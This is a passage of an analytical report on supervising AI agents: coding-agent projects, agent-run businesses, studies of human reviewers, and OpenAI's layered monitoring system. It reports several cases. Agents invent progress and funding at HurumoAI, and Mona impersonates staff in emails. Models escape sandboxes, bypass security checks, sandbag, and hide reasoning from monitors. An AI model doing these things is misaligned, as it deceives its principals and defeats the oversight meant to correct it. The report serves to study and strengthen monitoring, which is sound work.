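Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a pseudonymous programmer tried to compile it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports 34 compiler errors and says the programmer found no version among the last 100 commits that compiled cleanly. Cursor's tolerance for small errors probably explains part of this, and Lin says that such a system needs a clean-up pass before release. A week later Willison watched the browser display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly. The agents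 had built something that worked, but readers of the announcement could not easily check this.

The agents had also made decisions nobody asked for. One switched JavaScript off. Others used outside libraries in a browser they were supposed to write from scratch, including a JavaScript engine that one agent added because other agents hadn't finished theirs. Lin blames gaps in his instructions, and a later run had a list of forbidden libraries.

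Cursor did keep a joint record of every message, action and command output, with timestamps, and used its own AI tool to search it for patterns. Lin found that major problems tended to recur across many agents and tool calls. This counts against the strong claim that no monitor can judge the activity together, at least for frequent problems. Searching the record doesn't help much with rare problems, which reading a sample is also likely to miss.

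It is also unclear whether the project needed so many agents. Willison (2026) describes an engineer who produced a solid basic page renderer with one agent in three days. Its code came to 20,000 lines, which a person could plausibly read in full.

### HurumoAI: a company that made up its own progress

The journalist Evan Ratliff started a company called HurumoAI in summer 2025 to find out what agents would do with ordinary office jobs. He tells the story in his podcast, *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists the staff. Kyle was chief executive alongside Ratliff, Ash ran technology and product, Megan ran sales and marketing, Jennifer ran human resources, and Tyler was a junior salesman. The agents had email addresses, phone numbers and Slack accounts, and their main task was to create an app.

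The agents regularly reported work that had never happened. Ash described in detail a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones, although no development had taken place. Kyle claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff recalls agents phoning him unexpectedly to describe things they had supposedly done that day.

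The inventions lasted because each agent had a document that recorded every event in its working life, and it consulted the document before each conversation. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff explains that Kyle's instructions gave him only a basic role as a start-up founder. When Ratliff asked about his background, Kyle said that he had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. This answer went into the document, so Kyle found it and repeated it the next time anyone asked, and the repetition was recorded too. Ratliff thinks the document has grown to about 300 pages.

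A monitor that read those pages would find many consistent mentions of Stanford and no sign that they all came from one improvised answer. Comparing the agents' reports wouldn't necessarily help, since one agent can repeat what another has told it. It would have been easy to expose the false progress report by checking the code, which had not changed, and the investment by checking the bank account. Monitors therefore need some records that the agents don't write themselves.

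Ratliff guesses that about 10% of what his agents told him was made up. If that is right, and the errors are independent, a decision based on five of their reports has a 41% chance of relying on at least one that was made up. He found that being the only human executive made more work for him, because he had to keep checking what was real.

In the best-known episode, he joked about a company offsite. The agents treated the joke as a real plan and exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours. They had used up $30 of credit by the time he shut them down. At other times, they did nothing unless somebody prompted them.

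A simple alarm on the number of messages would have flagged the offsite, a harmless joke, within minutes. Ash's false report took a single message, so an owner who monitored only message volume would have believed it.

The agents were also poor managers. Ratliff hired a human intern, Julia, to work under Megan, and the agents gave her tasks and then forgot about them. Jennifer once sent Julia eleven messages in one minute to ask how things were going. Megan fired Julia by voicemail and then wrote to her as though she still worked there.

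Still, under a tight structure the agents produced a working prototype within three months. The app, Sloth Surf, browses websites for people who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary. Ratliff says thousands of people use it, but the company hadn't made any money by May 2026.

### Shops and a café with real money

Andon Labs, which built the Vending-Bench simulation, also tests agents by giving them real businesses. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a Claude agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, while people restocked the shelves. Anthropic reported that the agent ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025 and lost money. It sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to pay into an account it had made up.

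Ratliff advises caution about such stories, because small changes in an agent's instructions can greatly change its behaviour. He says Anthropic hasn't released the full instructions for its vending machine, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour was role-play. The same caution applies to his own company, since he told his agents to act like people at a start-up.

Andon Labs has since moved on to full shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, describing his own company's work, says these agents hire staff, manage supply chains and pass labour inspections with no human making decisions. He also doubts that people could run the original vending machine much better.

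Its café in Stockholm looks less successful. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, hires staff and manages the stock, while human baristas make the coffee. AJC's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports sales of more than $5,700 from mid-April into May. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. About a month of sales at a new café is weak evidence of how well it is managed.

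Mona also sent emails to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees because it thought officials would answer a person faster. Somebody told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A program that checked each email's signature against its sender would have blocked both attempts, while a ban on using the first name would not have prevented the second attempt.

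PYMNTS adds that Andon Labs formally employs all the workers and doesn't regard the café as a commercial venture. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that the company calls it a "controlled experiment". This arrangement is a sensible way to protect the staff, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no human makes the decisions, because a person at Andon Labs can overrule Mona and the company bears the losses.

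Founders and companies gave these figures to journalists, and none comes from audited accounts. Sales are also easier to report than profit, which has to account for rent, wages and the time of the people who stepped in.

### Organisation charts, budgets and approvals

Software for agent-run companies largely copies the controls of an ordinary firm, though its vendors like the phrase "zero-human". An organisation chart sets which agents take orders from which, budgets limit what each agent may spend, and certain actions wait until a person approves them.

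ClickUp, which makes project management software, uses a chart of this kind for its own agents, though it isn't a zero-human company. Fortune (2026) reports that the chart lists every agent by name, with its running cost and a human owner who is responsible for its work and answers its questions. While demonstrating the chart, ClickUp's Evans came across an agent that cost $9 per run, which didn't worry him because it rarely ran.

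Limiting a cost is much more effective than displaying it. HurumoAI's agents kept planning their offsite until Ratliff stepped in, whereas a $5 cap would have ended the discussion without him. Naming an owner also helps only to the extent that the person has time to oversee their agents. Someone responsible for fifty agents may not be familiar with any of them.

Approval points are harder to scale in a business than in software. If 0.8% of the kitchenware shop's 50,400 weekly actions were irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's API records, the owner would have about 400 to approve. At ten seconds each, that would take just over an hour. But deciding whether to sign a supplier's contract may take ten minutes, and at that pace the approvals would take 67 hours a week. The owner could reduce the load by approving only large payments and letting the agents make small ones, but the discounts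 that customers talked Anthropic's agent into would probably have fallen below any such limit.

### What can take the place of a test

Bun's tests could show within minutes that a change was wrong, regardless of who had made it or what the agent said about it. The C compiler could be checked against GCC. No program can check in the same way whether a shop should have cut the price of its kettles. Sales may rise because of the lower price or because of the weather, and nobody can observe what would have happened at the old price.

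Some parts of a business allow strict checks. A program can compare payments with invoices, and reported work with the files that should contain it. These checks would have caught several of the failures described here, but they wouldn't catch an agent that chose a bad supplier, paid it correctly and recorded everything accurately.

Outsiders provide another check, though they may be slow. LinkedIn forbids automated accounts and quickly banned most of HurumoAI's agents, but Kyle lasted long enough to collect over 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing department invited him to give a video talk to its employees, and the company banned him the next day.

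Software teams shouldn't be too confident either. The agents that put empty stand-ins into Bun met the goal of getting the code to compile, and the 19 regressions got through a million checks. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and Bun's had built up over years of use. A new company run by agents would start with no tests and might well ask the agents to write them.

### How much a few cases can prove

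The Bun project shows that one engineer can direct 64 agents through a million-line change. One success doesn't show how often this would work, and Bun was close to an ideal case, with an exact model to copy, an excellent test suite and the engineer who knew the code best.

The people who report these cases also have something to gain. Anthropic employs both Sumner and Carlini and sells the models they used. Cursor sells coding agents, and Andon Labs attracts business by testing agents in public. Ratliff has the opposite incentive, because a failure such as an agent planning an imaginary offsite makes a better podcast than routine work. I would trust everyone except Ratliff more on what went wrong in their own projects than on how well the projects went overall.

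HurumoAI began with models from mid-2025, and newer models may make things up less often. But its memory would still store whatever they made up as fact, so the problem might become rarer without going away.

The cases provide even less evidence about how often such teams cause serious harm. If the three software projects were a random sample and none of them caused any, serious harm could still occur in up to 63% of such projects, at the usual 95% confidence level. And they aren't a random sample, because a company whose agents had deleted a customer's database would have little reason to publicize it.

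## Studies of the people who supervise agents

Sumner published a detailed account of how he supervised Bun's 64 agents, but most supervisors never write one. Researchers therefore interview them, analyse their employers' records, or give them work with planted errors and count how many they find.

### What developers do instead of watching

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, three researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used software agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers wanted heavy users at well-funded firms and expected other people to find oversight harder.

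These developers did a lot of oversight before an agent started, as well as monitoring it live and reviewing its output afterwards. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and maintained files of standing instructions. The researchers call this a priori control. In co-planning, they drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small parts they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the list of activities partly reflects their questions.

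The developers rarely watched agents live, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect this is because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and needed only a glance. If so, the finding may not apply to agents that run for hours. Watching also helped little, because correcting an agent mid-run often didn't work. One developer would instead stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

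They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation, instead of watching closely. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing things he hadn't asked for. A program could easily check run length for thousands of agents, but run length becomes a less useful sign as long runs become normal. It also misses quick failures, such as the single message in which HurumoAI's Ash reported work that had never happened.

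The developers discussed reviewing agents' work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. One read every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code themselves. An agent asked to fix one thing might also change others, so three rounds of corrections could mean reading everything three times.

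To save time, the interviewees judged the agent's plan instead of its code, skimmed its summaries, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent most with unfamiliar work, such as code that used a library they didn't know. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if their answers agreed, although two similar models can easily make the same mistake. Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are or how many errors they let through.

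### More code for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

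| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. The number of developers also grew, so total output rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

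The number of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer grew only about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A comment is an imperfect sign of careful reading, since a careful reader may have nothing to say. Still, the company's capacity for careful review seems to have grown with its staff and hardly at all with its use of AI.

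Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed by letting more changes skip careful review.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. It fell by only six percentage points, but combined with the higher volume, that left about five times as many pull requests unmerged. The share of reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix, rather than a new feature, than they were after their other changes.

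This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that some of the lost human review had done little. It doesn't show that the unread code is safe, because a lenient reviewer approves bad changes along with good ones, and people revert only the faults they notice. According to the paper, its measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

They also call their results an upper envelope because conditions were unusually favourable. The company was young and keen on AI, did not cap each developer's spending, and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Company-wide trends also contributed to the doubling, so their main estimate of the gain for a given developer is lower, at 1.46 times. The upper envelope applies to output, and a firm with a smaller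 increase and no automated reviewers could put more strain on its people than this company did.

AI-written code doesn't seem quicker to review, either. At this company, AI-labelled pull requests went through about as many rounds of review as others of similar size, but took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

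Anthropic has the same problem. According to its paper *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and human review had become "a new bottleneck". The 90% figure that Anthropic's leaders have quoted includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

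Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If review takes a share r of the time needed for a change, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

Suppose review takes a fifth of the time and writing code takes the rest. If writing code becomes eight times faster, the whole process becomes only 3.3 times faster, and review takes up two thirds of it. Even if writing code took no time, the process would be only five times faster. This gives a company a strong incentive to shorten review, whether or not shorter review is safe.

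Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change as well. Engineers had missed the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, and when Anthropic tested Claude on the old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of them.

### How many errors people miss

In their account of oversight saturation, Reid and colleagues list four ways a heavy load weakens human review. People trust automated output too much (automation bias), approve by reflex after many requests (decision fatigue), stop paying attention (disengagement), and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. Reid and colleagues call these mechanisms well studied but give no effect sizes, and the evidence that they affect people who supervise AI agents is very uneven.

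The evidence is strongest for automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the automatic checks in another third, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the rest. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

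Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. They readily noticed faults when a check failed, so they mainly struggled with errors that produced no warning. This is a problem for developers who take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.

The successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and the failures 5.8. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect. Even so, checking one short function properly seems to take minutes, whereas the calculation for the fleet of 30,000 agents left ten seconds to check each action.

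If the fleet's reviewers recognised only 39% of the bad actions they read, the chance of catching at least one of 100 bad actions by reviewing a 1% sample would fall from 63% to 32%. People may do better than this laboratory rate in real work, where they know the code better and have more at stake. But defects are also much rarer there than in the experiment, where two thirds of the tasks contained one, so people have less reason to look for them.

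The experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to automation bias, because nobody reviewed the same code believing that a person had written it. Reviewers who believed that might have missed just as much. Older experiments on predictive software made comparisons of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't improve accuracy, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. In a 2020 study, dermatologists were less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Those tools gave one recommendation per case, which is much easier to check than an agent's long trajectory.

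Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings on aquarium passes. In another task, the participant trusted the log's count of three items in a shopping cart that contained two.

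The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants. Still, a firm that measured only review speed would have concluded that the new display worked.

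People may do even worse at finding errors when they supervise a team. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes one person working with a lead agent and several specialist agents. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialists' errors. The lead agent caught between 41% and 48% of all errors, including many of its own.

However, the person found a different kind of problem by checking whether the results made physical sense, whereas the agents were good at tracing faults through code and logs. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had shifted towards one structure in the material and away from another, and the agents then found a bias in how they were collecting data. A person who catches only a small share of errors can therefore still be useful if the agents would have missed those errors.

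### Fatigue, inattention and lost skill

The evidence on decision fatigue comes from user complaints rather than experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. The paper attributes automatic approval to fatigue, since some users would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

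But someone may turn off 300 requests because answering them, at ten seconds each, would take 50 minutes. Fatigue would mean that the 300th decision is worse than the first. To measure it, researchers would have to place similar errors early and late in a queue and compare how many of each people catch. The rise in silent approvals at the company in He and colleagues' study doesn't show that reviewers were tired, because busy or trusting reviewers can also approve without comment.

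The evidence on disengagement consists of interviews and one small experimental result. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One said they checked closely at first but became "mindless" once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Attention may fade as soon as things go well, but the contrast is probably exaggerated. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session, and there is no obvious reason why seeing a failure and then one correct task would make them do so much worse than that. Eleven tasks by six people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

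A laboratory session is too short to show loss of skill. One of the 12 interviewees said their coding was getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. In the experiment, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. So if supervising agents reduces programming skill, people will probably catch fewer errors, but these figures compare different people and don't show anyone getting worse.

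This worry is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge argued in her work on the "ironies of automation" that a person who takes over only when a machine fails gets little practice at the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, to keep them in practice. That would take up some of the time a firm's agents save, and knowing how many decisions are enough would require measuring how fast the skill fades.

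### Less supervision or different supervision

On a more favourable reading, experienced users move their supervision to where it does more good rather than reducing it. This fits Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. It also fits the interviews, since a developer who has forbidden deletions and agreed on a plan has less need to watch each step. Sumner made a similar shift when he revised the agents' workflow and left the individual changes to them.

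The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives this reading little support. Participants with more programming skill caught more defects, but those with more experience with AI agents didn't. However, 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from that experience. The tasks were also small and fixed, so experienced users had little chance to restrict the agent's permissions or break up the work, and their advantage may come from doing those things.

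A lack of feedback may explain why experience alone didn't help. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but feedback is a likely cause too. In ordinary work, people rarely find out about the silent errors they missed, so they could use agents for a year without getting better at catching them.

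Counting interruptions can't separate the two readings, because a count doesn't show whether the user stopped anything harmful. Counting clicks and keystrokes could easily make the best reviewers look idle, because participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they failed.

Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the work that people approve and measuring how many they catch. To test fairly whether people are supervising less or just differently, a firm would have to plant some errors in the agent's behaviour as well as in finished work. For example, it could make an agent attempt a forbidden deletion in a test environment, so that a user who had blocked deletions in advance would get credit for the block. The firm would then follow the same people as they gained experience, on tasks of similar difficulty. As they read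 less, the share of planted errors that got past all their precautions would rise if they were supervising less, and stay level or fall if they were supervising differently.

This would take more data than the laboratory studies have. A firm would need nearly 400 planted errors at each level of experience to reliably detect a change in the catch rate from 39% to 49%, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 silent defects in total. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. A company with that many could plant 800 errors over a year in about 1% of them, provided it removed every error before release.

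## Models that monitor agents: what operators report

A company that plants errors can learn how much its reviewers miss, but its agents may still produce far more than those reviewers can read. OpenAI uses a language model to review the work of its internal coding agents and pass suspicious cases to staff. Since March 2026, OpenAI has published several accounts of this system, which together give some idea of what it catches, what it costs and what it leaves out. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and the one detailed outside review covers the system only as it stood in July.

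### Five months without a top-level alert

The March version of OpenAI's monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, as Tarre reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). It read the agent's whole conversation, including instructions, tool calls and their results, as well as its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it classified any problem by category and severity and alerted the staff who investigate. The alerts came too late to prevent harm during the session, but they could limit any harm that followed. OpenAI's internal agents are a demanding test for the monitor because they can read the code behind some of the company's safeguards and might try to change it.

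In five months, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

Moderate alerts came about seven times a day, which is few enough to handle easily. If "tens of millions" means 20 million trajectories, one in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. Even if all of these alerts were false, the false-alarm rate at that level would have been 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate assumed for the fleet of 30,000 agents. The assumed rate therefore looks achievable, at least for coding agents, though any monitor can reduce its false alarms by missing more real problems.

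The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. If the true alert rate is p, the chance of seeing no alert in N trajectories is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. With 20 million trajectories, it is therefore fairly safe to say that fewer than one in 6.7 million would raise a top-level alert. But this is a limit on the rate of alerts. To get a limit on the rate of serious misbehaviour, one has to divide by s, the share of serious cases that the monitor flags at that level:

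misbehaviour rate < 3 / (N × s)

| Share of serious cases the monitor flags | Serious cases that 20 million trajectories could contain without an alert |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0% | no limit |

Nobody knows which row applies, because OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor probably catches the smallest share of cases for scheming, because a scheming agent would try to look normal and OpenAI has no confirmed real case to calibrate the monitor on. The formula also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If thousands of copies of one model behaved badly in the same inconspicuous way, the monitor might miss all of them.

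OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence that the share is high. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others they hadn't reported. But employees report what they notice, so this mostly tests the monitor on conspicuous cases. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, although OpenAI says the test is easier than real deployments in several ways.

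Most of what the monitor found was overeagerness. One agent was denied access to a resource and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. The wording of its instructions had encouraged this, and after OpenAI rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. Discoveries like this can make a monitor worth running even if it would miss an agent that was deliberately hiding its goals.

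### What the 99.9% referred to

OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. In July and August, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining how much agent activity its monitor covered and whether an agent could in principle disable it. They could see the code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

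METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of its internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two researchers also found new vulnerabilities in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

The two coverage figures may both be right, because the first describes coding agents and the second describes agents in general. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. METR estimated the unmonitored share at 6% to 25%, compared with 0.1% in the other figure. The July attack on Hugging Face began in this gap, during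 evaluations where OpenAI had no misalignment monitor running.

### Judging where a run is heading

The March monitor read whole trajectories, but only after they had ended. Many of the controls that could stop an agent mid-task checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones.

This proved inadequate for an OpenAI model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff used it. In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and was told to post its results only on the company's Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, after spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given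 up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A monitor that reads a session after it ends can't undo such a disclosure.

In another case, a security check blocked the model, which got past it by a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The model wrote to the user and in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the check, so any monitor that read the reasoning along with the actions could easily detect this intention.

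OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, where its recall had been getting worse. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session if it finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue.

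This relies heavily on the judgment of the user, who wants the task finished and may have seen many false alarms. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. If users learn to press "continue" by reflex, pausing a session will provide little protection.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It didn't publish the number of replays, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. The model may also behave differently in a replay, because its output is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation exactly.

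Even a perfect result on a small set is weak evidence. If a monitor caught all of 20 serious cases, it could still miss up to 14% of such cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. The replays may also have included failures that OpenAI had used to design the safeguards. If so, they wouldn't show how the monitor handles new ones.

"Low severity" also understates some of the misses, which look mild because of what happened rather than what the model attempted. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines, and failed.

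OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the first few weeks after it restored access. The blogger thezvi credits OpenAI for the pause but objects to fixing failures one by one. He thinks learning from deployment works if it leads a company to the underlying problem, and that otherwise each fix only postpones a worse failure.

### A fifth more computing

OpenAI expanded the system again after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, each more thorough and more expensive than the last, followed by a human response.

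The layer that uses the least computing power consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal numbers as it works. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reviews the earlier history and can run code to test what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. Network logs are hard for an agent to make up, unlike the progress reports that HurumoAI's agents invented.

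OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If the probes always missed some kind of misbehaviour, it would have to happen about 14 times before the reviewer had an even chance of seeing an example. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activity from OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from staff use of Codex, its coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer.

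The reviewer looks at an agent's activity when a turn finishes, and also each time the agent condenses its history because its context is filling up. A very long turn could therefore go unchecked for some time. OpenAI is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes between checks.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers, though the figure varied widely between types of work. That is far more than the 1% calculated for a single reading in the worked example, presumably because OpenAI checks during runs and examines suspicious cases several times. The extra computing is still tolerable for a company that considers the risk serious.

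If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which is a sensible default.

OpenAI tested the expanded system on a recording of the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, on the incident that led it to expand the system, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

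A case from September is better evidence, since nobody staged it. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, while training was still running. But a company can only describe the cases it has found, so one quick detection doesn't show how many other cases its monitor missed.

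OpenAI has also kept expanding its monitoring. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

These monitors depend heavily on the chain of thought. The long-running model's plan to get past a security check was easy to recognise because the model wrote it down. If it had written less, a monitor would have had to infer the plan from steps that each looked acceptable.

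OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary text.

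Forkast gives second-hand figures for the change. Astra scored 60.9% on tests of control over its own reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the same length. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of cases. Astra's safety documentation, as quoted by The Stack, reports that monitorability was also significantly lower when monitors had the full context, including the actions.

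OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. This is only partly reassuring, because Gizmodo quotes a test from the same documentation in which just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately short reasoning. An agent at a company with a well-publicised monitor might already know about it without being told.

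OpenAI also argues that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but the result would be the same if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. A drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability is also falling, just as zero alerts prove little unless the monitor's catch rate is known.

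According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute. The company wants ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

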